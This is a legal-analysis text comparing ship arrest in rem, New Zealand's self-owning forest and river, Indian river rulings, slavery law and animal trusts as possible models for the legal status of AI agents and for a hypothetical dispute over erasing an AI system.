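A shipowner has all the main rights of ownership, including the right to scrap the ship. The lawyers who defend the ship in court act for the owner, or sometimes for a bank that has lent money against it. Nobody has to act for the ship's benefit. A marshal who arrests the ship will keep it afloat, but only to preserve its sale value. If upkeep is using up that value, the court can sell the ship early, to a buyer who is then free to scrap it.

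Under Kurki's bundle theory, a ship has some of the onerous incidents of legal personhood but hardly any of the passive ones. Slavery in the American South imposed a similar pattern on people, who suffered from it. The pattern does not harm a ship, which has no welfare interests, but it would be a bad model for any being that has them.

The ship's personality mainly benefits claimants, but it can also help the owner by limiting what the owner can lose. In *The China*, the judges recalled that in medieval maritime law the owner's liability was incidental to owning the ship, and the owner could escape it by abandoning the ship to the creditors.

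Modern statutes partly preserve this rule. An American law of 1851 lets an owner who had no part in the fault and did not know of it cap its liability for many claims at the ship's value after the accident plus the earnings from the voyage. When the container ship Dali destroyed Baltimore's Key Bridge in March 2024 and killed six workers, its owner and manager asked a court to cap their liability at about 44 million dollars, far less than a new bridge will cost. Many other countries base the cap on the ship's size instead. Owners can also put each ship in a separate company with no other assets and rely on the limited liability of companies.

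### A proposal for AI agents without owners

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Toronto suggest maritime law as a model for AI agents, meaning AI systems that act on their own over long periods. They see legal personhood as a set of obligations that a society can assign to solve practical problems. They imagine an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. Years later it harms someone, who finds that there is nobody to sue. A similar problem could arise if volunteers around the world had written the agent's code and no single person was responsible for what it did.

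Their solution is to make the agent itself the defendant. If it lost, a court could seize the money it uses to operate or "arrest" its core software. For this, the agent would need a stable identity, such as an entry in an official register or a cryptographic address. No one would have to decide whether the agent was conscious, just as admiralty judges did not have to believe ships were conscious to hear suits against them.

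This would let somebody who had lost money to an agent sue a known account without first spending years looking for the person behind it. A court could also decide how several victims should share whatever the account held.

But actions in rem work well for ships largely because ships are valuable and somebody wants them back, so an owner or insurer usually posts security within days. No owner or insurer would do this for an ownerless agent, so the proposal applies the ship model where arrest puts the least pressure on anyone to pay. The threat of arrest also encourages shipowners to hire careful crews. It would make an ownerless agent more careful only if its software responded to the risk of losing money, and its programmers may not have designed it to.

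Developers might also disown their agents on purpose. Some shipowners abandon old ships, with unpaid crews still on board, when the debts exceed what the ship would fetch. A developer could similarly release an agent with little money, collect the early profits and leave its victims to sue the agent. To prevent this, a statute could keep anyone who built, released or profited from the agent liable wherever they are at fault. Most claims against ships work this way, since the claimant can sue both the ship and its owner.

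### What a court could seize from software

Money is the easiest thing to take. A court can order a bank to freeze an account. American prosecutors also already bring actions in rem against cryptocurrency, as they did in 2020 against about 69,370 bitcoins from Silk Road, a former online drug market, after a hacker who had taken the coins surrendered them. But a court can't move cryptocurrency unless somebody hands over the secret key, and an AI agent might be the only holder of its key.

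An agent might also have a web address, prepaid time on rented servers and passwords for services it uses. For the web address, there is a precedent in a 1999 American statute that lets a trademark owner sue a domain name in rem when no American court has power over the person who registered it. This works because the company that runs the register can transfer or cancel the name. The servers would normally belong to a hosting company, which could switch the agent off if a court ordered it to.

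The software itself is harder to seize. A ship can only be in one harbour at a time, whereas a program can run on thousands of machines. A marshal who seized one copy might find another serving the same customers an hour later. Selling the copy would probably raise little money too. A buyer pays 10 million dollars for a ship because nobody else will have it, but no one would bid for a copy of the agent's code if it were free to download. If such an agent held 40,000 dollars and caused 3 million dollars of damage, the victims would share whatever was left of the 40,000 dollars.

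It is also unclear which copies of a program a lien would cover. If it covered all of them, thousands of people who had downloaded the program innocently could have their copies seized. A lien on only the copy that did the damage would let the others carry on the business free of the claim. Maritime law partly solves this problem for ships by often allowing a claimant to arrest another ship that belongs to the same owner. In *The Indian Grace*, the cargo's owners served their writ on a sister ship. But that rule depends on a common owner, which these agents lack.

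A court might even decide that ownerless software isn't property. The US Treasury used its sanctions powers to block the programs behind Tornado Cash, a service that hides where cryptocurrency came from. Nobody could alter or switch off some of those programs, and in 2024 a federal appeals court held that these were not property under the sanctions law because no one could own or control them. A statute for AI agents could define property more broadly, but a marshal would still have no way to stop such a program.

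Shipping's insurance rules may be a better model. An international treaty requires large oil tankers to carry insurance for pollution damage and lets victims sue the insurer directly. A legislature could forbid hosting companies to run an agent without a similar certificate. The insurer could then pay victims even if the agent's own account was empty. This arrangement would rely mainly on the insurer and the hosting company, neither of which would need the agent to be a legal person. A rule that lets victims proceed against an unclaimed account would not require legal personhood either, since people can already sue property such as silver.

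### The deletion dispute with an arrested system

If the AI system in the deletion dispute had the legal status of a ship, the result would be much the same as if it were only property. The firm would keep the 2 million dollars and could erase the system, and no one without an unpaid claim could object.

Suppose that the system had given a customer faulty engineering calculations that caused 3 million dollars of damage, and that the law gave the customer a lien on the system. If the customer had the system arrested, the firm could not erase it while the arrest lasted. The firm could end the arrest by giving security and could then erase the system immediately. If the firm did not appear in court, the court would sell the system for 1.2 million to a buyer who could also erase it. The firm would keep the 2 million unless the customer also won a case in personam against the firm.

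The lien might even make erasure more likely. A lien on a ship is worth nothing if the ship no longer exists. A firm that expected a large claim could therefore erase the system before the customer reached a judge, although it might face penalties for destroying evidence. Legislators could ban erasure once a firm learned of a claim, but the ban would exist to protect the customer's money and would end when the customer was paid.

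A charity that wanted to save the system might try to rely on the law of salvage. Someone who rescues a ship or its cargo from danger at sea can earn a reward, secured by a lien, even if the owner never asked for help. English law has no general rule like this for things on land, so a statute would have to extend it to software. Even then, a rescuer generally earns nothing for help given after the owner has reasonably forbidden it. The danger to the system would come from the firm that owns it, and the firm could refuse the charity's help.

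## Rivers and land that hold title to themselves

Since 2014, New Zealand's parliament has made a forest, a river and a group of mountains legal persons and given them land that used to belong to the state. These are the clearest cases so far of legal personality replacing ownership by someone else. A ship, by contrast, can be sued in its own name but still has an owner who can scrap it.

### Stone's case for guardians

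The best-known argument for giving nature legal rights is *Should Trees Have Standing?* (1972), by the American law professor Christopher Stone. (Standing is the right to bring a particular case to court.) In one of his examples, a paper mill saves 500,000 dollars a year by discharging waste into a stream. A farmer downstream loses 20,000 dollars a year, and cleaning up the stream would cost 300,000. Traditionally only the farmer could sue, and the mill could pay him 25,000 a year to put up with the pollution. If he did sue, the court would count his losses but not the dead fish, and he would not have to spend the damages on the stream.

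Stone proposed that a court should be able to appoint a guardian for the stream, as it does for people who can't manage their own affairs. The guardian could sue in the stream's name even if the farmer was content. The court would count the damage to the stream, and the money awarded would go into a trust fund to clean it up. Stone didn't think giving the stream rights would rule out every dam or felled tree, since people's rights have limits too.

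Stone hurried to finish his article because the US Supreme Court was considering a case about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a California valley. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, lost four to three because it had not claimed that the resort would harm any of its members. Justice William Douglas dissented, citing Stone, and argued that the valley itself could be a party to the case, just as a ship can. The club then amended its claim to mention members who used the valley, and Disney never built the resort. People who use a place can often defend it in their own names. The guardian Stone proposed matters most when nobody uses the place, or when the people who do would rather be paid than protect it.

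### Ending the state's ownership

Stone's proposal would leave the stream's owner in place. New Zealand's parliament went further, mainly to settle Māori claims against the state. Te Urewera is a forest of about 2,100 square kilometres and the homeland of Tūhoe, a Māori people. It became a national park in 1954. Tūhoe wanted it back, but in 2010 the prime minister ruled that out. Under the eventual compromise, neither side would own it. According to an official statement on the bill (Parliamentary Counsel Office, 2013), Te Urewera would "effectively own itself, in perpetuity".

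The New Zealand Parliament put this into law in the *Te Urewera Act 2014* and took the same approach in the *Te Awa Tupua (Whanganui River Claims Settlement) Act 2017* and the *Taranaki Maunga Collective Redress Act 2025*. The table compares the three Acts; iwi are Māori tribes.

| Legal person | Land it receives | What stayed outside | Who chooses the people who act for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Te Urewera | Most of the former national park | The Crown's huts and other buildings, existing leases, Crown minerals | Tūhoe trustees appoint six board members and the conservation minister appoints three |
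| Te Awa Tupua (the Whanganui River) | The parts of the riverbed that the Crown owned, with some exceptions | The water, the fish, private stretches of the bed, bridges and other structures | Iwi with interests in the river nominate one person and a minister nominates the other |
| Te Kāhui Tupua (Taranaki Maunga and nearby peaks) | The national park around the mountains | Water, wildlife, existing private property | Iwi and the Crown appoint equal numbers |

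The 2017 Act describes the Whanganui as "an indivisible and living whole" from the mountains to the sea, but the Crown gave up only what it owned, so the river holds title to only part of its bed and none of its water. It also has no control over the use of that water, which affects its condition most. Parliament preserved existing permits, including those that let Genesis Energy divert water from the headwaters for hydroelectricity until 2039. New applicants don't need the guardians' consent to dam the river or take its water either, although a planning authority may decide to treat the guardians as an affected party.

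Nobody can sell or mortgage Te Urewera, and only a new Act of Parliament can remove land from it. The river's guardians can't sell the bed the Crown gave the river, but they can lease parts of it for less than 35 years. New Zealand has no constitution that overrides statutes, so a later parliament could repeal all three Acts by an ordinary majority. The history of Taranaki Maunga shows how easily Parliament can take land back. The Crown confiscated the mountain in 1865, and in 1978 Parliament returned it to a Māori trust board and immediately took it back for the national park. A government that repealed one of the Acts now would break a settlement it had signed with iwi, which is a serious political deterrent but not a legal barrier.

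### The guardians' duties and money

Two people act for the Whanganui River in an office called Te Pou Tupua, which the Act describes as the river's "human face". They must act in the river's interests, and the Auditor-General checks their accounts. Officials must consider a project's damage to the river even if these guardians have consented to it. Under the planning law in force in 2017, officials normally disregarded a project's effects on anyone who had agreed to it in writing, but the New Zealand Parliament made an exception for the river. In company law, by contrast, shareholders who approve a director's conduct can prevent a solvent company from suing over it.

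Te Urewera's board members must promise not to pursue their own interests at the land's expense, but whoever appointed them can remove them at any time. If the board can't reach agreement, a decision needs 80 per cent of the votes, including at least two from members appointed by the minister. When all nine members vote, any two of them can block a decision.

The river has its own fund, to which the Crown contributed 30 million New Zealand dollars under the settlement deed. The guardians must award the Crown's contribution to competing applicants, but they can spend the income from it on their own costs. Te Urewera owns itself, but its funding is less secure because it relies on the two parties that gave up their claims to it. The Tūhoe authority and the Department of Conservation share the board's budget equally unless they agree otherwise, and each decides for itself how much to spend on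 running the forest.

### The burned huts

The best-documented dispute about these guardians was over the huts in Te Urewera. There were 53, built for walkers and hunters, and the Department of Conservation's huts still belonged to the Crown. The department runs the forest with the Tūhoe authority, Te Uru Taumatua, and the two are supposed to agree on a plan every year. According to the law firm Franks Ogilvie's *Case brief*, they failed to agree on one for 2021/22 or 2022/23. In 2022 the board nevertheless decided to demolish 43 huts, and people acting for the Tūhoe authority burned down 29.

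Wharenui Tuna, a Tūhoe man who had used the huts since childhood, obtained an interim court order against further destruction. The broadcaster RNZ (2023) reported that ten more huts burned down after the order, though the Tūhoe authority denied responsibility. In December 2023 the High Court held that the demolition had been unlawful. Manuel (2023) reports that the judge faulted the board for having no proper plan and the Crown for claiming to adopt one afterwards, but rejected a complaint about consultation. In 2024 the court formally declared the decisions unlawful but refused the heavier remedies Tuna wanted, according to Scoop's *Te Urewera Board And Tūhoe Look To The Future After Court Resolution*. The Bay of Plenty Times reported that the Tūhoe authority later withdrew its appeal.

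Tuna could sue without asking to be the forest's next friend because the board is a public body whose decisions a court can review. But he was defending huts and the people who used them, and the judge could decide the case on the missing plan without considering whether the forest was better off without the huts. It would be much harder to show that the board had failed the forest itself.

The board's independence is also open to question. Tāmati Kruger chaired the board when it decided to demolish the huts, and he chaired the Tūhoe authority when the court gave its final ruling. The authority's trustees appoint six of the nine board members, and some Tūhoe elders had challenged the way the authority held elections for those trustees. In October 2024, the Supreme Court reinstated a lower court's orders about the elections (Courts of New Zealand, 2024).

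### The Ganges and the Yamuna

In March 2017 the High Court of Uttarakhand, an Indian state in the Himalayas, declared the Ganges, the Yamuna and their tributaries legal persons without transferring any title. The case began as a complaint about people building on public land beside a canal. The judges relied on the decisions about Hindu deities because many Hindus worship both rivers. Ten days later they issued a similar ruling covering glaciers, lakes and forests.

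The rivers received no land or money. Their guardians were the director of the national programme to clean up the Ganges, Uttarakhand's most senior civil servant and the state's chief lawyer. If the state allowed a town to pour sewage into the Ganges, one of its own officials would have had to take it to court. In New Zealand, ministers choose some of the guardians, but iwi choose the others.

Uttarakhand's government appealed against the arrangement to the Supreme Court, arguing that the rivers flow through other states where its officials had no authority, and asking whether flood victims could now claim damages from the rivers. The court suspended the ruling on the two rivers in July 2017, so nobody knows how the guardians would have behaved. The question about floods was a fair one, and New Zealand's parliament had dealt with similar questions in advance. For example, the Crown must still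 deal with any contamination in Te Urewera that dates from when it owned the land.

### Whose idea of a river's good

If Kurki is right that a river has no welfare, its guardians cannot find out how it is faring the way a child's guardian can find out whether the child is in pain. They must instead choose which people's idea of a good river to serve. Stone answered a version of this objection by saying that he could tell from the dry grass that his lawn needed water. He thought this was easier than working out what the United States wanted, yet lawyers routinely speak for the United States in court. But dry grass is a reason to water the lawn only if somebody has already decided that it should be green.

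New Zealand's parliament decided what counts as good for Te Urewera and the Whanganui River. Te Urewera's managers must, as far as possible, preserve its native species and exterminate introduced ones. Possums, introduced from Australia, can destroy native forest, but other plants would replace it, so preferring the native forest is a human judgement. Parliament defined the river's "health and well-being" to include economic well-being, which only people can have. A group of up to 17 members, one of them appointed by Genesis Energy, draws up a strategy for the river's health.

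Many Māori would say the objection wrongly separates the river from its people. The 2017 Act includes a saying, which it translates as "I am the River and the River is me". Whanganui Māori regard the river as an ancestor, and its descendants have a responsibility to care for it. A Māori speaker quoted by Scoop compares getting to know the Taranaki peaks to getting to know one's grandparents, and says legal recognition encourages other people to see the mountains that way too. On this view, the river's health and its guardians' health depend on each other, so the guardians aren't outsiders deciding what is good for it. This view also explains why the Crown apologised in 2025 for cutting people off from their ancestral mountain as well as for taking their land.

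This is a good answer to the charge that the choice of guardians is arbitrary, since it explains why these people should speak for the river. It is less helpful when the descendants disagree, as Tuna and the Tūhoe authority did. It also depends on a centuries-long relationship, which newly appointed guardians of an AI system would not have.

### The deletion dispute with a system that owns itself

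Suppose a statute gives the AI system title to its own software and appoints two guardians, one nominated by the firm and one by a public regulator. The 2 million dollars would go into a fund that the guardians must spend for the system's benefit. The firm could not erase the system because it would no longer own it, and the guardians could not sell the system.

However, the system would probably not own the servers it runs on, just as the Whanganui River doesn't own its water. The servers' owner could switch them off when the contract ended, and the guardians would have to rent others for as long as their money lasted. If the statute preserved existing rights, as New Zealand's statutes did, the firm might keep a licence to sell the system's services, in which case it would receive most of the next 2 million.

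The two guardians might also disagree. If the firm's nominee refused to approve a budget, nobody could pay for storage, so the statute would need to require the fund to pay for it automatically during a deadlock. If somebody erased the system anyway, a declaration like the one Tuna won would come too late, so an independent custodian would need to hold a copy from the start.

An AI system with a river's status would also be at risk when a newer model replaced it, as it would with a deity's status. If the Whanganui River changes course naturally, land that the Crown gave it can go back to the Crown once that land is no longer part of the riverbed. If a statute similarly let only a firm's current model hold title to itself, the firm would regain title to each old model and could erase it.

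The system's guardians would have one advantage over the river's. The deletion dispute assumes that the system has welfare interests, so there would be a fact about whether it was better off running or in storage. The guardians might get this wrong, but they could correct the mistake with better evidence.

The hardest step would be taking title from the firm. In New Zealand the Crown gave up its own land, and private owners keep their parts of the riverbed unless they agree to transfer them. In many countries, including the United States, a legislature that took a profitable AI system from a firm would have to pay for it. But a firm about to erase a system to save on storage presumably doesn't value it much, unless it fears that a competitor will get the code. A cheaper law could therefore leave ownership alone until the firm decides to erase the system, and then require it to offer the system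 to guardians first.

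## Enslaved people and animals: legal standing for owned beings who can be harmed

Enslaved people had welfare interests, as many animals do, unlike companies, idols, ships and probably rivers. Legislatures and courts have treated both enslaved people and animals as property while giving them a few of the incidents of legal personhood, so these cases show what happens when an owned being can suffer from the arrangement. Slavery wronged human beings, and comparing their legal position with that of a cat or an AI system implies nothing about the moral worth of any of them or what they are owed.

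### The trial of Amy

In 1859 a federal jury in Virginia convicted an enslaved woman named Amy of stealing a letter from a post office in Patrick County. Under an 1825 Act of Congress, "any person" who stole from the mail faced two to ten years in prison. Her lawyer, John Howard, asked for a new trial, arguing that a slave was property and therefore not a person under the Act. According to the report of *United States v. Amy*, Howard appeared "for the owner", Samuel Hairston.

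Howard argued that Amy had no money to pay a fine and no liberty to lose in prison. He said that if the Constitution promised her a jury of her equals, the court would have to summon twelve slaves and address them as gentlemen. He also argued that imprisoning her would take Hairston's property for public use without paying for it, whereas Virginia compensated owners when it hanged or transported a slave. Hairston had no objection to a state punishment, and Howard said Amy should be "whipped, and sent about her business". He feared that she would spend years in a Washington prison and then be released among people willing to help her escape to the North. The argument that she was not a person protected Hairston's claim to her labour and might have deprived her of a chance of freedom.

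Chief Justice Roger Taney, who heard the motion with the trial judge, refused a new trial. Two years earlier he had written the *Dred Scott* decision, which denied that Black Americans could be citizens. He pointed out that the Constitution called slaves "persons" even in the clauses that protected slaveholders. He argued that if the Act did not cover slaves, a thief could train one to rob the mail, and nobody could convict the thief because a slave could not testify. A slave, Taney wrote, "is a person, and also property". The government therefore had to pay the master if it took a slave as property, for example to drive wagons in a war, but the Constitution did not require it to pay him when it punished a slave as a person for a crime.

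Amy therefore had a duty to obey the criminal law. She had a jury trial, and Taney said that if Virginia had already punished her for the theft, he would have suspended her sentence and referred the case to the president. But he observed that because a slave could not own property or contract for a loan, even a small fine might turn into life imprisonment, and he doubted that a court could lawfully allow this. The Federal Judicial Center's summary of the case describes the result as obligations for enslaved people and rights only for slaveholders.

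Taney did consider Amy's welfare at one point, when he reasoned that a slave dreads prison as much as a free person does and feels it as severely. Her interest in liberty mattered to his argument because it meant that prison would hurt her.

A Virginia decision that Howard cited shows the imbalance more clearly. John Poindexter's will let the people he enslaved choose between freedom and sale. In 1858 the state's highest court held that they could not make this choice because slaves had no legal capacity to choose. Yet Virginia's courts could treat enslaved people as having a will of their own when trying them for crimes.

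### Counted as persons for their owners' benefit

James Madison had described the same double status in 1788 in *Federalist 54*, one of the newspaper essays written to win support for the Constitution. Critics asked why slave states should get seats in Congress for people they treated as property. Madison answered through an imagined Southerner, who says that slaves "partake of both these qualities". The Southerner reasons that they are property because they must work for a master who can sell them, but also persons because the law protects their lives, even against the master, and punishes them for violence.

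The Constitution counted three fifths of a state's slaves when it allotted House seats and direct taxes, so 100,000 enslaved people added 60,000 to the state's population count. Commonplace's *Not "Three-Fifths of a Person"* argues that people today misread this as saying Black people were three fifths human, and reports finding no such phrase in the debates of 1787 and 1788. Enslaved people could not vote, so the extra seats gave more power to the free voters of the slave states. Counting each enslaved person in full would have given their owners even more power.

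The protection that Madison's Southerner mentioned was also weaker than it sounded. In 1829 the Supreme Court of North Carolina overturned the conviction of John Mann, who had hired an enslaved woman called Lydia for a year and shot and wounded her as she ran from a whipping. Judge Thomas Ruffin held that the courts could not punish a master for battery on a slave, and that someone who hired a slave had the same power during the hire. He admitted the rule was harsh but thought slavery could not work without it.

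### Francione's case against owning animals

The American legal scholar Gary Francione has argued since the 1990s that animals are in a position comparable to that of enslaved people. The human has a property right in the animal, even when welfare laws appear to weigh the interests of both. Statutes forbid "unnecessary" suffering, and in practice judges ask whether the suffering was necessary for the owner's chosen use. If farmers normally castrate piglets without pain relief, a court will seldom call it cruelty. Francione concludes that the animal nearly always loses, and that people should stop owning animals instead of trying to own them more kindly.

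His best-known opponent, the law professor David Favre, illustrates the problem in *Living Property* (2010). A young man who sets fire to a neighbour's dog because he likes the smell will probably be convicted in any American state. A university researcher who burns a dog's skin to study how it heals may be exempt from the cruelty law because a legislature has approved that use, even though the two dogs could suffer equally.

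Holroyd (2024) illustrates a further objection with Lollybomb, an animal that belongs to the author's brother. Abolitionists object to the brother's power to interfere with Lollybomb for his own purposes. On this view, kind treatment doesn't solve the problem, because a kind owner still has that power, just as a kind slaveholder did.

Francione's argument about weighing interests explains a great deal about farms and laboratories, but owners don't always win. In 2008 Californians voted to ban cramped cages for about 20 million laying hens, although the cages were profitable. In North Carolina, private groups can sue to enforce the cruelty laws, and in a case that reached the state's appeal court in 2007, a charity took more than 300 neglected dogs from a couple's home and became the dogs' owner. Ending ownership would not by itself guarantee animals protection, because the interests of wild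 animals, which nobody owns, can also be outweighed. The US Navy estimated that sonar exercises off California would cause 564 injuries to marine mammals, and in 2008 the Supreme Court let the exercises go ahead because it gave more weight to military training.

In *Ownership and Justice for Animals*, the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane argues that justice requires ending only some of the incidents of ownership. This fits Honoré's list, since a dog's owner could keep the power to decide where the dog lives but lose the liberty to have it killed. The owner would still be in charge, which an abolitionist could object to, but someone has to be in charge of a dog in a city. Parents have similar control over small children without owning them, which suggests that the most important questions are whom the control must benefit and who can enforce that duty.

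### Dividing the title to a cat

Favre (2000), in *Equitable Self-Ownership for Animals*, proposes a way to keep owners and make them answerable to the animal. He borrows it from the trust. Suppose that a father puts 1,000 Microsoft shares in trust for his son. The trustee has legal title, so the trustee's name is on the register and the trustee can sell the shares. The son has equitable title, which means that the benefit of the shares belongs to him and he can sue a trustee who misuses them. (The name comes from the English courts of equity, which developed from about 1400 to correct unfair uses of legal ownership.)

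Favre gives the example of Zoe, a cat owned by a couple called the Willards. He thinks they should be able to sign a document that keeps legal title with them and gives Zoe equitable title. Zoe would then be both the property in the trust and its beneficiary. Favre calls the human a guardian instead of a trustee because the main duty is to give the cat a decent life, not to account for money. He would base the details on cruelty laws and on what parents owe their children. A legislature could also make this change for a whole species at once, perhaps starting with primates.

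If someone burned Zoe with cigarettes today, a prosecutor could bring charges, but Zoe would get nothing towards her vet's bills. Under Favre's scheme, a court could appoint someone to sue on her behalf for compensation and an order to stop the abuse. If the Willards divorced, the judge would consider which home was better for the cat, regardless of who had paid for her.

Favre finds precedents in the law of slavery. Some American owners left the people they enslaved to trustees, who were to take them to a free state and release them there. He also cites a North Carolina decision that upheld a trust with an enslaved person as its beneficiary. The first precedent supports him less than it seems to, because those trustees held legal title as a step towards ending it, whereas the guardians of Zoe, a house cat, would hold it for the rest of her life. He has practical reasons for this difference,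 since she cannot look after herself and somebody must be responsible for her.

Favre later developed the idea into "living property", a fourth legal category beside land, ordinary possessions and intellectual property. He lists eight rights for animals in this category, including care, adequate space, a suitable owner and the ability to own property. A review of his later book, *The Future of Animal Law*, describes abolition as intuitively sensible but predicts enormous economic effects, and argues that Favre's approach would be easier to introduce. Cupp's *Animals as More Than "Mere Things," but Still Property* proposes a smaller change, strengthening welfare laws without letting animals sue. It also discusses France's 2015 decision to describe pets and some other animals in its Civil Code as living beings gifted with sensitivity, while keeping them under the rules for property.

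### Whether the division survives a sale or a killing

Favre lets the guardian sell the animal. The buyer would receive only legal title and would take over the duties to the animal, so a sale need not harm it. But Favre says that without an official register, the duties would bind only a buyer who knew or should have known about them. A dishonest guardian could therefore destroy the animal's rights by selling it to someone who had no reason to ask. Favre suggests a public register or a recognised tattoo. A maritime lien gives stronger protection, because it binds even a buyer of the ship who has never heard of the collision that gave rise to the lien.

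The guardian could also take the animal to another state. Favre accepts that the new state's law would then govern, so the animal would lose its equitable title if that state did not recognise it. For an enslaved person, a move could instead bring legal protection. English courts held in 1772 that a master could not forcibly remove James Somerset, an enslaved man, from England, although colonial law treated him as property.

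Killing is a harder case for Favre's proposal. He notes that an American owner can usually have a healthy cat killed if the method isn't cruel. If a neighbour held equitable title to the cat, killing it would wrong the neighbour, so killing Zoe should wrong Zoe once she holds equitable title to herself. Favre also says that a dog, a horse and even a snake have an interest in living, but his eight rights do not include a right to life. He expects people to keep raising chickens for food, and says that a chicken may be able to object to its living conditions but not to its end use.

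Favre's rules about death make the gap worse. When the animal dies, its equitable title ends and the guardian gets full title to the body. Any money the animal had would normally go to the guardian too, as the holder of legal title, unless the donor had arranged otherwise. A guardian who killed the animal would therefore remove the only claimant and also inherit from it. Inheritance law generally stops murderers from inheriting from their victims, and Favre's scheme would need a similar rule. It would also need someone who could go to court while the animal was still alive.

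The division of title can therefore survive a sale if a reliable register exists. But an owner's power to kill the animal would defeat the division unless the legislature removed that power, much as it forbids the owner of a listed building to demolish it. Prall (2025) applies the bundle theory of legal personhood to sentient animals and argues that American law should begin to give them rights to bodily integrity and liberty, and probably to life. A right to liberty would go well beyond the position of Favre, who keeps sheep and thinks they can satisfy most of their interests within a fenced area.

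### How American pet trusts work

One part of Favre's scheme already exists, since every American state now lets people leave money in trust for an animal's care. Many have adopted section 408 of the Uniform Trust Code, a model law. Under that section, the trust lasts until the animal dies. The person who sets it up can name someone to enforce it, and if they don't, a court can. Anyone with an interest in the animal's welfare can ask the court to appoint or remove this person.

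This separates the jobs that a firm or a temple manager often combines. The trustee holds the money, a caretaker looks after the animal, and a third person can take the trustee to court. Courts have sometimes gone further and appointed a guardian for the animal itself. In 2002 a Florida judge appointed one to represent chimpanzees who were due to benefit from a trust. In 2007 a court in Shelby County appointed one for a dog whose owner had died, with instructions to find out what was best for the dog and not to act as its advocate.

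Judges can also reduce the fund. Under the Maine Legislature's *Maine Revised Statutes*, as under the model law, money in the trust must go to its intended use unless a court decides that the trust holds more than that use requires. The surplus then usually goes to the person who set up the trust or to that person's heirs.

The most famous reduction was in New York, which has a similar rule. Leona Helmsley, a hotel owner who died in 2007, left $12 million in trust for her Maltese dog, Trouble. Trouble's caretaker estimated the dog's costs at about $190,000 a year, including $100,000 for security guards, $60,000 for his own fee and $1,200 for food. In 2008 a judge cut the trust to $2 million, enough to cover those costs for more than ten years. The other $10 million went to Helmsley's charitable foundation and to two grandchildren she had left out of her will. Trouble died in December 2010.

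Favre thinks that a pet with a trust holds equitable title to the money and is to that extent a legal person. The official commentary on the model law, which the Kansas Judicial Council reprints, groups animal trusts with charitable trusts as trusts that lack "beneficiaries in the usual sense". A court's power to cut the fund suggests that the commentary is right. If Lauri, the baby with an inheritance, had 12 million dollars and needed only 2 million, no judge would give the rest to his relatives. Trouble's money was for keeping the dog comfortable, and the excess was released. In this respect the dog's position was closer to a Hindu deity's than to a child's, although the dog, unlike the deity, could enjoy what the money bought.

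Pet trusts also do little to limit a living owner, because they usually begin when the owner dies and mainly control the money. Courts have been more willing to prevent an animal's killing after its owner has died. In 1964 a Pennsylvania court refused to enforce an instruction in Ida Capers's will to have her two Irish setters killed, although she could lawfully have had them killed while she was alive.

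### Animals as claimants

In the best-known recent cases, the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American advocacy group, has asked courts to free captive animals through habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging unlawful imprisonment. In 2014, a New York court ruled against chimpanzees because they cannot bear duties. Soderberg, writing in the *Vermont Journal of Environmental Law*, says the court relied on a mistake in a law dictionary. The dictionary had defined a person as a being capable of "rights and duties", and later corrected this to "rights or duties".

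Courts have continued to reject claims for animals since the correction. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled 5–2 against Happy, an elephant at the Bronx Zoo. The majority held that habeas corpus protects the liberty of human beings, and worried about how a ruling for Happy would affect farming, medical research and pet owners. Judge Rowan Wilson replied in dissent that earlier courts had used habeas corpus to free enslaved people, whom the law then treated as property. The majority's worry is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that property cannot hold a right. In January 2025 Colorado's Supreme Court unanimously rejected a similar case about five elephants at a Colorado Springs zoo, holding that an elephant is not a person under the state's habeas statute, however intelligent it is.

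Liberty is one of the hardest rights to combine with ownership, but an Oregon court has rejected even an animal's claim for money. Lawyers sued in the name of a neglected horse called Justice for at least 100,000 dollars towards his care, after his former owner had pleaded guilty to neglect. In 2022 the state's Court of Appeals held that a horse cannot sue, partly because an animal cannot take on the responsibilities of a party to a lawsuit. Yet Oregon courts count each neglected animal as a separate victim when they convict its owner. An Oregon horse can therefore be the victim of a crime, which is one of Kurki's passive incidents, but cannot claim compensation for it.

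In a 2004 case about whales, a federal appeals court said that nothing in the Constitution stops Congress from letting animals sue in their own names, as companies and ships do. Building on Favre's work, Fernandez (2020) argues in *Not Quite Property, Not Quite Persons* that animals already have some rights while remaining property.

American courts seem most willing to recognise animals as legal persons when no owner stands to lose. Reason's *Cocaine Hippos, Monkey Copyrights, and a Horse Named Justice* reports that the only animals an American court has treated as legal persons, even in a limited sense, are hippos in Colombia. They are descended from four that belonged to the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar. In 2021 a federal court in Ohio accepted them as "interested persons" who could collect evidence from two American experts for a lawsuit in Colombia. No one had claimed the hippos as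 property or opposed the request.

A 2007 dogfighting case involving the football player Michael Vick fits the same pattern. Federal prosecutors sued about 53 pit bulls in rem, naming the dogs as defendants just as claimants name a ship. After the government took title, the court appointed a law professor as guardian to advise on what should happen to the 48 dogs that remained. The zoos that owned the elephants, by contrast, opposed the cases and won.

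In 2016 a judge in Mendoza, Argentina, granted habeas corpus to Cecilia, a chimpanzee living alone in the city's zoo, and ordered her transfer to a sanctuary in Brazil. She gained company and more space, but people still decided where she lived.

### The deletion dispute with a divided title

If a legislature gave the AI system only the legal status that Amy had, the firm would keep the 2 million dollars and the system could face prosecution. A court might order it erased as punishment, and on Taney's reasoning the government would owe the firm no compensation. Virginia's law made it a crime for a master to murder a slave, so the firm might need a legal excuse if it erased the system, but the system could not testify about what the firm had done.

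Under Favre's scheme, the firm would keep legal title and become the system's guardian, while the system would hold equitable title to itself. Favre says that an owner need not pay an animal for ordinary work, since it gets food and shelter in return, but that it should have a share of any money its efforts bring in, such as a racehorse's prize. He doesn't say how large that share should be, but for sales of animals worth more than 10,000 dollars, he suggests putting 10 per cent of the price in trust for the animal. If the legislature applied the same rate to earnings, the system's trust would receive 200,000 dollars and the firm would keep 1.8 million.

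A court-appointed representative could then ask a judge to stop the erasure. The system could pay for its own storage out of the 200,000 dollars, so the firm would struggle to show that it had to erase the system. The firm's better argument would be that Favre never forbids a painless killing, and that an owner may have a healthy cat put down. The outcome would depend on whether the legislature had added a right to life. If the legislature had copied Favre's rules about death without adding that right, the firm could erase the system and would also inherit the money.

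The firm might prefer to sell the system to a company in a country that does not recognise divided title, where the company could legally erase it. To prevent this, the legislature could require a judge to approve any sale abroad.

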